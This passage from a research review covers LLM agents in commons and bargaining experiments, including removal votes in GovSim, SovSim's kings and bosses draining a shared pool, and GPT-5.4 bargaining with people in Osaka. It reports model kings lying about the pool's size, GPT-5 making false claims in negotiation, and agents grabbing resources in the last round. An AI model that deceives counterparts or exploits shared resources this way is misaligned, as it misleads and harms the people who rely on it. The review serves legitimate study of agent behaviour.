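In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it yields 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. Someone has to leave or starve unless the group has saved enough beforehand. None of the 40 groups without laws reached the end without starvation, compared with one group that had laws.

Across all three versions of the game, 17 percent of the agents' proposals would have immediately removed at least one agent. Voters passed only 1.6 percent of these proposals, compared with 35 percent of proposals to limit catches.

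Self-preservation explains part of this. In the harshest version, agents voted for their own removal only 6 percent of the time. But the agents a law would have spared supported it only 18 percent of the time, even though it would have left them more fish. Many of the proposals were also drastic, and 91 of the 118 would have removed two or more agents at once. The only one that passed removed four agents, including the one that proposed it, and it produced the only successful run.

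Rehm then replayed a vote on one law while changing what it did and when. When the law removed an agent immediately and voters saw that agent's name, they approved it on 8 percent of ballots. Approval rose to 55 percent when the removal would happen only in a later round, so no name appeared. Most voters knew what they were approving, since two-thirds of their explanations of the delayed law mentioned the removal.

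Turning on extended reasoning raised the number of successful runs in the harshest version from 1 to 11 out of 40, and the groups removed members in all 11. Reasoning helped the group survive here, whereas in the public goods game it coincided with free-riding. A shared treasury of 100 units also led to 11 successes, but in 10 of those, sharing out the savings kept all five agents alive. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote led to only 6 successes.

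The wording of the prompt affected the votes even more. When the lake could no longer feed everyone, agents approved their own removal on 34 percent of ballots. Adding one sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 percent, and adding one about self-interest cut it to 2.5 percent. Approval for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points with a note that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning, but by only 10 points with a note that the removed agent would not survive.

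## What does one agent do when it controls what the others leave?

In GovSim, all the agents choose their catches at the same time, so none of them can see what the others have left before choosing. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes SovSim (Sovereignty over the Commons Simulation), in which Abhilekh Borah gives one agent that advantage. SovSim adapts a laboratory game that Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) ran with people and reported in *Bosses and Kings*.

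### The pool and the payoffs

Four copies of a model share a pool of $120. Each month they take money out in multiples of $3, and whatever remains doubles by the next month, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. Otherwise the game lasts twelve months, and every prompt states how many months are left. The agents can't talk to or punish one another.

Borah ran four versions:

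- With equal power, all four agents choose at once and can take at most $30 each.
- With a boss, three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and then takes up to $30 itself.
- With a king, three peasants choose first, again taking at most $30 each. The king can then take everything that remains.
- With a king who can misreport, the king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose. The peasants see only the announcement, which may be false.

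An agent's payoff for the month, in points, is

(own extraction) / 3 + (pool remaining after everyone has taken) / 4.

An agent that takes another $3 gains 1 point from the first term and loses 0.75 from the second, for a net gain of 0.25. Each of the other three agents loses 0.75 points, so the group loses 2 points in total.

The group therefore earns the most if nobody ever takes anything. Each agent would get 30 points a month, and the group 1,440 over the year. A lake is different, because fish are worth nothing until someone catches them. A group that takes $60 a month also keeps the pool full but earns only 960 points. Borah's efficiency measure nevertheless treats $60 a month as ideal. GPT-4o groups with equal power scored only 0.81 on it, although they earned 1,052 points on average, more than any other model's groups in that version. Survival and points are better measures of how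 a group did.

### Why a selfish king should hold back

Suppose the peasants take $30 between them and leave $90. If the king then takes $30, it earns 25 points: 10 for the money it takes and 15 for the $60 it leaves. The $60 doubles to $120, and the king can do the same next month. Over twelve months it earns 300 points. If it takes all $90 in the first month, it earns 30 points and the game ends.

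More generally, a king who finds R dollars and takes x of them earns

x/3 + (R − x)/4 = R/4 + x/12.

Each extra dollar the king takes now earns it only a twelfth of a point. Once less than $60 remains, each extra dollar taken also shrinks next month's pool by $2. If the king then has to take $2 less next month, it loses two-thirds of a point, eight times what it gained. As long as the peasants don't change their behaviour, a king who cares only about its own points should leave exactly $60 every month except the last, when it should take everything. In the example, this earns it 305 points.

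The peasants' position is harder because the value of taking more depends on what they expect the king to do, whatever the king actually intends. If a peasant expects the king to leave the pool alone, taking another $3 is worth 0.25 points. If it expects the king to take whatever remains, the same $3 is worth a full point, because nothing the peasant leaves will come back to it.

### Which groups reached the twelfth month

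The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which the pool lasted all twelve months.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
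| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models, out of 55 | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |

Compared with when the agents had equal power, the survival rate was on average 34.5 percent lower under a boss, 72.7 percent lower under a king and 87.3 percent lower under a king who could misreport the pool.

These figures apparently count a group as surviving even if it emptied the pool in month twelve. Llama-3.3-70B groups with equal power earned exactly 920 points in every run, which is what four agents earn if they take $15 each per month for eleven months (880 points) and then $30 each in the last (40 points). Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash had the same total. Agents with equal power therefore also seem to have emptied the pool in the last month, when they no longer needed to preserve it.

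Five runs is a small sample, and these provide less evidence than five independent runs would because Borah used a temperature of zero. At that setting a model always picks its most likely next word, so repeated runs tend to come out alike. Gemini's five groups under a king, for example, all earned 916 points. When Borah raised the temperature for two of the models, GPT-4o's groups under a king survived in four of five runs at the two highest settings, down from all five, and GPT-4o-mini's still never survived. The large differences in the table are therefore believable, but smaller ones, such as that between DeepSeek-V3.2 and o3 under a king, may not be.

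### How the others lost the pool

GPT-4o-mini came closest to acting as a greedy king. In one run it took $72 of the $78 its peasants had left. In its written reasoning, it compared payoffs for the current month only and concluded that $72 was a good balance because it left something to regrow. The king earned 25.5 points, but the remaining $6 was below the collapse threshold, so the game ended. Taking $18 would have earned it 21 points that month and kept the pool full.

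Llama-3.3-70B's peasants took $15 each in the first month, and its king took $60 of the remaining $75. The pool started the second month at $30. The peasants cut back to $9 each, which would have been very modest a month earlier but now left only $3. Borah classes this as cooperation that failed to adapt. That description fits the peasants better than the king, which caused most of the depletion by taking $60 when it could safely take $15.

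GPT-5 seems to fail in yet another way. In the first month, its peasants took about $16 each on average and its king about $26, so the group left $47 instead of $60. They had taken only modestly too much and could have made up for it by taking less the next month. Instead, the groups kept taking too much and lasted 3.8 months on average. In one run, with only $24 in the pool, a peasant chose to take $15, reasoning that $30 might look greedy.

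Peasants played by o3 and o4-mini often took large amounts before the king had done anything. In one run, all three o3 peasants reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, and each took the maximum of $30. o4-mini's peasants took an average of about $27 each in the first month. An o3 king who did find money in the pool could be quite restrained, so the fear that led some of these groups to destroy the pool may have been unfounded. A similar expectation made Yuan and colleagues' agents fish first. SovSim's agents can't talk, so the king can't promise restraint and the peasants can't agree on a limit the way GovSim's agents did. Survival rates in SovSim might be higher if the agents could talk, though a king would be free to break its promise.

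Because one model plays every role, the table doesn't show whether the king or the peasants are to blame for a poor score. GPT-5 scored zero after its king and peasants all took somewhat too much. A GPT-5 king might well have kept the pool going with GPT-4o's peasants, who took about $12 each.

The word "king" could also have prompted models to act out a familiar character. Borah tested this by calling the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A" in otherwise identical games. As ruler, GPT-4o-mini still took 98 percent of what it found and ended the game in about a month, while GPT-4o took 30 percent on average and kept the pool going for the full year, as before. The titles evidently didn't explain how these two models behaved, but they were the extremes of the original sample, and a model nearer the middle might be more easily influenced.

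### What a limit on the leader does

A boss can take no more than a worker can, but having one still lowered survival. For example, after the workers had left $72, GPT-4o-mini's boss calculated that taking $30 would earn it 20.5 points that month and taking $27 would earn it 20.25, so it took $30. The pool was smaller the next month, at $84, and kept shrinking.

Still, groups lasted much longer under a boss than under a king. For the six models that Borah analysed in most detail, groups lasted an average of 8.2 months with a boss and 4.5 with a king. The boss's group lasted longer in 22 of the 30 matched pairs of runs, and the king's group lasted longer in one.

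This is partly because a boss can take at most $30, so if the workers together take no more than $30, at least $60 remains and the pool refills whatever the boss does. GPT-5's groups settled into this pattern, with the boss taking about $30 every month and the workers about $9 each, for a total of $57. An o3 worker reached the same figure in its reasoning and took $9 because it expected the boss to take the maximum. The workers kept the pool going by taking less, and each earned about 19 points in a normal month, compared with about 26 for the boss.

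Against a king, the peasants have no such protection. They can leave the entire $120 and still lose it.

### Right answers, wrong extractions

Borah tested whether the failing models understood the game by asking six of them 50 questions on each of several skills. All six were nearly perfect at working out next month's pool. When asked to choose between taking the maximum now and a sustainable plan that yields more over several months, they picked the sustainable plan 92 to 96 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini also chose a sustainable amount to extract in all 50 questions on that skill, yet its kings emptied the pool almost at once.

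Borah attributes the collapses to the kings' behaviour but goes too far in ruling out failures of reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's king hardly considered later months in its calculation. The quiz question directs the model to the long run, whereas in the game the model has to consider it unprompted. A king that applied its own quiz answers would have kept the pool alive out of pure self-interest, so these early collapses are poor evidence of selfishness.

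Borah also reports that, across the same six models, groups tended to last less time when the leader took a larger share of the remaining pool (a correlation of −0.93). Part of this correlation is built into the game, because a king who takes nearly everything ends it that month. The average share can also mislead. Llama's king averaged a moderate-looking 40 percent because it took 80 percent in the first month and nothing in the second, when the peasants had left almost nothing to take.

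### Sharing or waiting

A king who shares all year and a king who plans to stop sharing in the last month can act the same way for the first eleven. Suppose each peasant takes $12 every month, as GPT-4o's peasants typically did, leaving the king $84. The table shows the points each player would earn over the year under four kinds of king. The third row roughly matches how GPT-4o played the king.

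| What the king takes | King's total | Each peasant's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All $84 in the first month | 28 | 4 |
| $24 a month, then all $84 in month twelve | 281 | 213 |
| $15 a month, then $75 in month twelve | 272 | 240 |
| $12 every month, like the peasants | 264 | 264 |

The second row shows the best a selfish king can do. Over the year, this king gets 17 more points than a king who takes the same as everyone else, and each peasant gets 51 fewer.

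GPT-4o's king fell between these two. Through month eleven it usually left about $69, or $9 more than the pool needed to refill. It shared a little this way, giving up 0.75 points a month while each peasant gained 2.25. In month twelve it took about $75, up from about $15. Its reasoning in one run began, "This is the final month, so there is no need to consider sustainability". According to Borah, GPT-4o's kings and peasants mentioned in every final-month explanation that the pool would not regrow.

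o3's king followed the selfish plan almost to the dollar. In the first month of one run it found $69, calculated that each dollar was worth a twelfth of a point, and took $9 so that exactly $60 remained. In the runs that survived, it too took a large share only at the end. As a boss, o3 once took $9 when it could have taken $30 without shrinking next month's pool, which cost it 1.75 points. That looks generous, but its stated reason was that a larger take might provoke the workers into taking more later.

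Gemini 3.1 Flash had the most restrained king, who took 15 percent of the remaining pool on average. The king took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in only one month of twelve, while its peasants did so every month. But a selfish king facing greedy peasants would also cut back, because it needs $60 to remain in the pool even if it can take little itself. If the peasants took $18 each, the king's best choice would be $6. Gemini's groups also earned less than the 960 points they would have earned by keeping the pool full and never taking more than $60. They must therefore have cut into the pool at some point, and the one month when the king took more than an equal share was most likely the last.

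Patient self-interest therefore explains most of the restraint in the surviving groups, though GPT-4o's king also shares a little. Patience may be enough to preserve the pool, because few real fisheries or forests have a known final month, and a patient, selfish ruler has no reason to destroy a resource it expects to use again.

Agents also stop holding back at the end of other repeated games. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent held back less in the next-to-last round, and in the last round play moved to exactly the choice that maximised a player's own profit. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that stopped contributing to a shared fund in the final round because nobody could cooperate with or punish them afterwards. This was common in all versions of the experiment.

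Not every model does this. The Claude Opus models in Affonso's games cooperated in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma well above the 10 to 20 percent rate typical of people, and their reasoning in that round still referred to fairness and mutual benefit. SovSim included no Claude models, so it did not test the family that seems most likely to keep sharing as king until the end.

A model may cooperate even in the last round because it pays no attention to which round it is. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested a model with 32 billion parameters. The model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, so it took some account of the game's length. But when the prompt said that a round was the last, it contributed its usual amount at every temperature but one, whereas people usually contribute somewhat less. Affonso likewise could not rule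 out that Claude isn't inclined to reason backwards from the end. What a king leaves in the final month is good evidence of sharing only if the king shows that it knows it could take more.

### When the king reports the size of the pool

A seller's bluff about its lowest price affects how two sides divide a gain. A king's false report about a shared resource can also affect how much of it regrows. If the king understates the pool, the peasants may take less, and the king can take the difference or leave it in the pool to double.

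Across the six models, the agents playing the king made 115 announcements, and 108 were false. GPT-4o and o3 made 83 of the announcements because their games lasted longest. GPT-4o and GPT-5 never told the truth, and o3 did so in 4 of its 43 announcements. The prompt allowed the king to announce a figure that didn't match the real one, so these results show how readily models lie when the rules permit it. They are weak evidence of whether models would lie without that permission.

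Five of the six models usually understated the amount in the pool. GPT-4o-mini overstated it, and in one run announced $150 although its peasants knew the pool could never hold more than $120.

Kings behaved differently after lying. In one run, GPT-4o's king announced $100 instead of $120, and the peasants took only $9 each. The king then took $60 of the remaining $93, for 28.25 points. It could have taken $33, earned 26 points and kept the pool full. In one run of the ordinary king game, the same model had taken nothing in the first month to encourage the peasants to hold back. In another run, o3's king announced $80 and then took nothing so that the pool would refill. This false report probably protected the pool, although one peasant remarked that it knew the true figure was $120.

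For the six models together, groups whose king could misreport lasted 0.7 months less than groups under an ordinary king, a difference that could easily be chance. The division changed more clearly. Payoffs became less equal, and the king's share of the remaining pool rose by about 9 percentage points. Borah therefore describes misreporting as a way for the king to redistribute the pool more than a way to destroy it.

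That analysis excludes Gemini 3.1 Flash, the model that changed the most. Its king went from preserving the pool in all five runs to losing it after three months in all five, and the king's share of what remained rose from 15 to 52 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 preserved the pool in three of five runs under each kind of king, and its two failures under a misreporting king came in about month eleven.

Just having the option to lie may change how a model approaches the role of king. Two people read a sample of the explanations and judged whether each showed concern for the group or only for the agent's own payoff. When GPT-4o's kings could misreport, the share of explanations showing concern for the group fell from 90 to 50 percent. Each sample had only about ten explanations, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

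Recognizing the king's lies did not help the peasants much. In the quiz, o4-mini identified every false announcement, but its groups lasted only 1.2 months. Knowing that the king is lying gives a peasant another reason to take as much as it can.

### How human kings behaved

Cox and colleagues ran their experiment with 280 students in 70 groups of four. The pool held $120, and the payoff formula was the same but used dollars instead of points. Each group played only one round, so a selfish king should take everything.

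The average peasant took about $17, and the average king took about $48 of the $70 that remained. By leaving $22, the king gave up $1.84 and each of the four players received $5.52 from the pool. These averages imply a total group payoff of about $55, much closer to the minimum of $40 than to the maximum of $120. Having a human boss, however, did not significantly change how much groups left in the pool compared with having equal power. People, like the models, did much more damage when nothing limited the last player.

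GPT-4o's king took $17.40 in the first month, roughly a fifth of what it found, whereas human kings took about $48, or about two-thirds. Borah reports that GPT-4o was the closest to human kings, but this is based on a misreading of the $18.16 in Cox and colleagues. That figure is the amount by which human kings exceeded the $30 that an ordinary player could take, and Borah treats it as the total they took.

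Even the corrected figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o's king had eleven months still to play and the human kings had none. GPT-4o's last month is a fairer comparison. If its peasants kept to $12 each, its king then took about $75 of $84, leaving the others less than the average human king did, although the model looks gentler than people at the start of the game.

Human kings took much less when the money in the pool had been contributed by the players. Cox and colleagues also ran a version with the same possible payoffs in which each player started with $10 of their own and could contribute to a common fund that tripled in value. The king could then take from what the peasants had contributed. Kings in this version withdrew only $0.63 on average, although the peasants were about as cooperative as in the other version. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity,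 because a contribution is a gift to the king, whereas in the other version the peasants can only reduce a pool that started full. SovSim uses only the version in which human kings took the most, so we don't know whether its models would also take less from peasants who had contributed.

Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024), in *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games*, had people play over many rounds, which is closer to SovSim. The powerful player had better information and could take what others had contributed or left. Groups again earned less when power was unequal, and the loss was greater when players took from a common pool than when they contributed to one. Those who moved first earned less than the player who moved last only when players took from the pool.

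## What changes when a person is on the other side?

In most of the experiments so far, every player was a language model. Some researchers have had people and models play the same game in separate groups, which shows how their habits differ. Others have had people play against a model or asked people what a model should do.

### The same trading game for people and models

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people in the United States with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a program written for the game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for each other colour, between 10 cents and $1 a chip. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, moving it from the first to the second creates a gain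 of 70 cents.

The three players take turns offering some chips of one colour for some of another, making nine offers in all. The other two players privately accept or refuse each offer, and if both accept, one is picked at random to make the trade. Participants received $4 plus their gains from one of their two games.

The program, which Qian and colleagues call a Bayesian agent, starts from the range of possible private values. After each acceptance or refusal, it rules out the values that don't fit. It always makes the offer with the highest expected gain for itself. Every group contained only one type of player. The table gives the results with three colours. The possible gain is the largest total that leaves nobody worse off than at the start.

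| Players | Share of the possible gain | Proposer's average gain from accepted offers | Average gain the proposer sought in refused offers | Chips given per chip requested, accepted offers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 59% | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agent | 80% | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.94 |

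The small difference in total gains between people and GPT-4o could easily be chance, but they traded differently. GPT-4o usually gave more chips than it asked for, and the other copies usually accepted. People typically proposed equal numbers of chips and refused one another more often. The Bayesian agents also refused many of one another's offers, yet their groups gained the most. (Qian and colleagues describe these differences in words and give no rejection rates.)

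GPT-4o's concessions didn't reduce its groups' totals, because whatever one copy gave away another received, and every copy had three turns to propose. Against a person or a Bayesian agent, the same habit could substantially reduce GPT-4o's own gains. The matching totals therefore don't show that GPT-4o would do as well as the people it bargained with.

Some of the concessions were probably mistakes. The prompt told the models to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade that would lose money. Yet with two colours, Gemini lost about 30 cents on average when its offers were accepted.

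Qian and colleagues attribute people's equal exchanges of chips to fairness norms. This is plausible, but the two sides value the chips differently, so swapping five for five can give one side nearly all the gain. Equal exchange is also an easy rule to follow. Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, offered exactly one chip for one about 90 percent of the time, which Qian and colleagues attribute to cautious, repetitive output. When people described their strategies, 112 answers mentioned maximising profit and 56 mentioned collaboration.

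Zhu and colleagues made a similar comparison with a job-offer negotiation, in which both sides gain by trading terms that matter more to one than to the other. On average, 23 pairs of business-school students achieved 87 percent of the largest possible joint gain. Pairs of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 achieved 94 to 96 percent, and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80 percent. When Zhu and colleagues then had the models keep private notes on the other side's priorities and plan each message, no model did significantly worse than the students.

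### GPT-5 against business students

Zhu and colleagues also had students bargain with GPT-5 at the end of their negotiation courses. In one case, the student was selling a small property to the model, and they negotiated only the price. In the other, they negotiated seven terms of a job offer, with the student as either the recruiter or the candidate.

The property case produced 82 deals in 89 sessions, and the job case 51 deals in 55. Zhu and colleagues analysed a random selection of these deals to balance who spoke first and other conditions.

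| Case | Deals analysed | Students' surplus share | GPT-5's surplus share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property price | 68 | 39.7% | 60.3% |
| Job offer | 40 | 53.8% | 46.2% |

GPT-5's lead on price is statistically clear, but the students' lead in the job case is not. In the property case, GPT-5 took 62 percent with the notes and planning and 58 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

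However, the students were always the sellers in the property case, and no pairs of students played it against each other, so part of the gap may come from the buyer's role. Roles can make a large difference. In another price-only case, played only by models, Zhu and colleagues' estimates imply that if two agents were equally skilled, one role would get about 62% of the surplus and the other 38%.

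The job case doesn't have this problem because students played both roles equally often, and GPT-5 had no advantage there. But the students had just received a lesson on trading one term for another, which may have helped them match GPT-5.

The students received course credit and individual feedback, and those who completed a deal could win $200 in a lottery. They didn't keep the surplus they negotiated, and the lottery gave them a reason to settle even at a poor price.

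### False claims and a good reputation

Zhu and colleagues measured lying and reputation only in games between models, so these measures don't show how GPT-5 treated the students. GPT-5 also served as the judge of lying, comparing each message with the speaker's private instructions and counting false statements of fact, such as an invented boss or a misstated price limit. As a player, GPT-5 made about 23 false claims per 100 messages, and 29 in the price-only case.

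GPT-5.2 rated each negotiator's reputation, meaning how suitable they seemed for repeat business. It scored integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct from 0 to 100, with 50 as average. GPT-5 averaged 64, slightly below the top score, which GPT-5.2 gave itself.

GPT-5 could score well despite its false claims because the reputation judge saw only the conversation, not the private instructions. The judge could penalise a lie only if it was detectable from the conversation. A student bargaining with GPT-5 would have had the same difficulty detecting lies.

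Two people also scored 96 of the conversations, and the judges' scores correlated fairly well with theirs (0.76 for lies and 0.73 for reputation). But when eight models judged all the conversations, they agreed only weakly on how many lies each contained. A better reputation did not bring a larger share of the surplus, and in cases with several terms, the side with the better reputation tended to get slightly less.

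### How people bargain with GPT-5.4

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people at the University of Osaka divide 100 points in each of ten separate games, one of which counted for payment. Player 1 makes an offer, and if Player 2 refuses, Player 2 makes the next one. If Player 1 refuses that offer, Player 1 makes a final one. Each refusal cuts the value of Player 1's points by 40 percent and of Player 2's by 60 percent.

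Player 1 is therefore in the stronger position, and working backwards shows by how much:

- In the last stage, a selfish Player 1 can demand all 100 points.
- In the second stage, waiting for those 100 points is worth 60 to Player 1, so Player 2 has to offer 60 and keeps 40.
- At the start, waiting for those 40 points is worth only 16 to Player 2, so Player 1 can offer 16 and keep 84.

Fu and colleagues randomly matched participants with other people in one group and with GPT-5.4 in two others. In one of the GPT-5.4 groups, nobody was paid for the model's points. In the other, participants were randomly paid either for their own points or for those of a GPT-5.4 agent that had played the same role against somebody else. Refusing GPT-5.4's offer in that group could therefore cost another participant money.

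| Result | Person against person | Person against GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's points may pay a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among people's 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| People's acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Games that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

People offered GPT-5.4 less than they offered one another, and earned more by doing so. As Player 1, they averaged 56.3 points against GPT-5.4 and 51.4 against a person. GPT-5.4 accepted 84 percent of their opening offers, only a slightly smaller share than human responders did.

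Overall, people were no more likely to refuse a low offer from GPT-5.4 than one from a person, but in the last five games they refused low offers from people more often than those from GPT-5.4. Fu and colleagues suggest that participants came to see a person's low offer as a deliberate slight. In a survey afterwards, those who had played GPT-5.4 also reported less anger and disappointment.

However, Fu and colleagues cite a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and colleagues (2025) in which people refused unfavourable offers from AI more often than comparable offers from other people.

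People refused GPT-5.4's opening offers 3 times when its points could earn money for another participant, compared with 18 times when they could not. A selfish player should have refused more often under this rule, because it halved the chance that their own points would be paid out and so gave them less to lose. The result supports Fu and colleagues' explanation that people did not want to cost somebody else money. But each group had only 26 people, who each made several such decisions, so a few people who refused repeatedly could account for much of the difference.

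However, concern for the other participant did not lead to higher offers. Fu and colleagues think Player 1's strong position may have outweighed this concern. A simpler explanation is that accepting 40 points helps both the responder and the other participant, while offering more leaves the proposer with less.

### What should a model do with someone else's money?

In practice, an agent usually bargains on behalf of a person or a company. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) examines what people consider appropriate in such cases. Participants rated every possible decision on a four-point scale, later converted to values from −1 to 1. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the ratings show what people believe others approve of.

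In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Half rated decisions made by a person, and the other half rated decisions that a person had delegated to a language model. Both groups rated an equal split highest. But people rated the model lower than a person for every gift from £0 to £7, while the ratings for larger gifts didn't differ clearly.

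Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people particularly dislike low offers from a model. Yet the rating for an equal split also fell by 0.20, about as much as for a gift of £4 (0.21) and more than for a gift of nothing (0.10). People may therefore partly object to letting a model decide at all. (Ratings for very low gifts may also have had less room to fall.)

The second experiment asked 1,505 people in the United States how appropriate it is to refuse an offer in an ultimatum game. They considered it just as acceptable for a model to refuse on someone's behalf as for a person. They also judged refusing a low offer the same way whether it came from a model or a person. But they found it more acceptable to refuse an offer of more than half if a model had made it. Niszczota and Antoniou interpret this as disapproval of a model that gives away too much of its owner's money.

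By these standards, a model that offers half comes closest to what people expect. However, neither experiment gave one side a better outside option, so we don't know whether people think an agent with one should still offer half. Owners who expect an even split may still not check their agents' deals, and Anthropic's employees did not seem to notice when they had a weaker agent.

### GPT-5.4 in the stronger position

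Of these experiments, only the one by Fu and colleagues clearly gives a model the stronger position over a person. As Player 1, GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 in 128 of 130 games in the group where nobody received its points, and in 125 of 130 in the other group. By keeping 60 percent, it extracted more than an equal share, but it left far more than the 16 points a purely selfish responder would need to accept.

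It is less clear whether the model also offered more than real people needed in order to accept. In the first of these groups, people accepted 86 percent of its opening offers, so keeping 60 points earned it an average of about 52 from first-stage deals. An equal split would have earned it at most 50. An offer of 30 would have earned as much as the model's actual offers only if at least 74 percent of people had accepted it. Even a selfish player might therefore have offered about 40.

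In later games, people accepted nearly all of GPT-5.4's low offers, so it might have gained by offering less. But it had no memory of earlier games and couldn't learn this. The human proposers did lower their offers as they gained experience.

GPT-5.4 may have followed a simple rule when it played as the weaker Player 2. After refusing an opening offer, it offered the person an average of 58 or 59 points. Fu and colleagues call this generous compared with people's counteroffers, but it is close to the 60 points that a selfish Player 2 should offer at that stage.

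The refusals are harder to justify, because in 40 of 41 cases GPT-5.4 turned down more than its own counteroffer would have earned it. If it kept 42 points in the second stage, they were worth only about 17 after the delay.

GPT-5.4 therefore proposed roughly 60 points for Player 1 and 40 for Player 2, whichever role it played. It may have divided the points in proportion to the two discount factors, which were 0.6 and 0.4. A habit of offering 40, the average human offer in ultimatum games, could explain its offers as Player 1 but not its counteroffers as Player 2. Repeating the experiment with other discount factors would test whether it divides the points in proportion to them.

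That repetition would still not show which advantage affects the model's behavior, because Player 1 makes the first and last offers and also loses less from delay. To find out, researchers would have to vary one advantage at a time while the model holds the stronger position. They could also give the model an outside option worth more than half the total, or tell it the person's price limit.

In a study summarised by Fu and colleagues, Chen and Huang (2026) had human retailers negotiate with language-model suppliers. Most results resembled those of negotiations between people, but the models got higher wholesale prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

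People in all these bargaining experiments could at least refuse a bad deal. None of the experiments put a model in charge of a shared resource, where people would not have that protection.

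## How far do these results generalise?

GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 points in nearly every game it played against people in Osaka. This consistency may reflect the experiment's setup rather than a settled habit, because all of those games used the same rules and penalties for delay. A company that sends an agent to bargain will write its own instructions, perhaps in another language, and the bargaining may last for months rather than three offers.

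### Roles and recipients

Older models changed their play when researchers gave them a character. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play as someone cooperative, competitive, altruistic or selfish. The model's choices matched these descriptions to some extent, and more closely in a single dictator game than in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

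The story around a game can matter as much as the player's character. Phelps and Russell describe an experiment by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari, who presented the same games as a meeting between chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, or a chat between friends. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 almost always cooperated in the story about friends and almost never did in the other three.

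*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) tested somewhat newer models and changed only the description of the recipient. Each player had 30 cents and could give any part of it to "Person X", who was described as either a "Bayesian", who uses group statistics when judging individuals, or an "egalitarian", who doesn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet always gave the egalitarian 15 cents and the Bayesian nothing. The median gifts from human players were the same, while GPT-4o's median was 15 cents for both recipients.

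So Claude went from an even split to complete selfishness, although the money at stake was the same. This probably isn't random sensitivity to wording, because people's choices shifted in the same direction. But it limits what an average from dictator games can tell us. Li and Shirado found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave away 41 points out of 100 to a partner it knew nothing about, whereas an agent dealing with a real counterparty will usually have some description of them.

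Instructions about the goal can also change how models bargain, though they don't always. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that models, like people, reject low ultimatum offers unless the prompt tells them to act as purely rational maximisers. Qwen3-8B is an exception, since it accepted offers of 10 percent in Bin Tareaf's games without any such instruction. The frontier models in the hold-up experiment by Yao and colleagues bargained just as hard without a profit instruction as with one.

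### Bargaining in another language

Nearly all of these experiments were in English. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, had pairs of different models bargain in English, Gujarati, Hindi and Punjabi. They used four older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and forbade step-by-step reasoning. They kept the rules in English and added a one-sentence instruction for each model to speak and bargain only in the chosen language.

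The table gives the results of their ultimatum game, in which 100 units were at stake. Each row covers 360 games.

| Language | Acceptance rate | Average opening offer | Proposer's average payoff | Responder's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 93.1% | 43.3 | 62.1 | 36.3 |
| Gujarati | 84.4% | 43.2 | 58.6 | 35.3 |
| Hindi | 88.3% | 45.1 | 59.4 | 37.0 |
| Punjabi | 86.7% | 38.0 | 63.3 | 33.4 |

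The drop in acceptance is statistically clear for Gujarati and Punjabi but not for Hindi. Language may not be the only cause, because the prompts in these three languages included a sentence that the main English games lacked. It ended with "Negotiate accordingly", which could have encouraged haggling. The low opening offers in Punjabi are better evidence of a language effect, because the Gujarati and Hindi prompts contained the same sentence and produced offers 5 to 7 units higher.

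Sinha and colleagues repeated the ultimatum game with two paraphrases of the sentence and with a version written in the target language's own script. Offers were lower in Punjabi than in the other languages with every wording, averaging between 37.4 and 41.1 in Punjabi and between 41.4 and 46.4 in the others. The proposers' win rate was less consistent. With one paraphrase, Punjabi proposers won 70.8 percent of the games that had a winner, compared with 52 to 57 percent with the other wordings. A researcher who had tried only that paraphrase would have reported a large advantage for the proposer.

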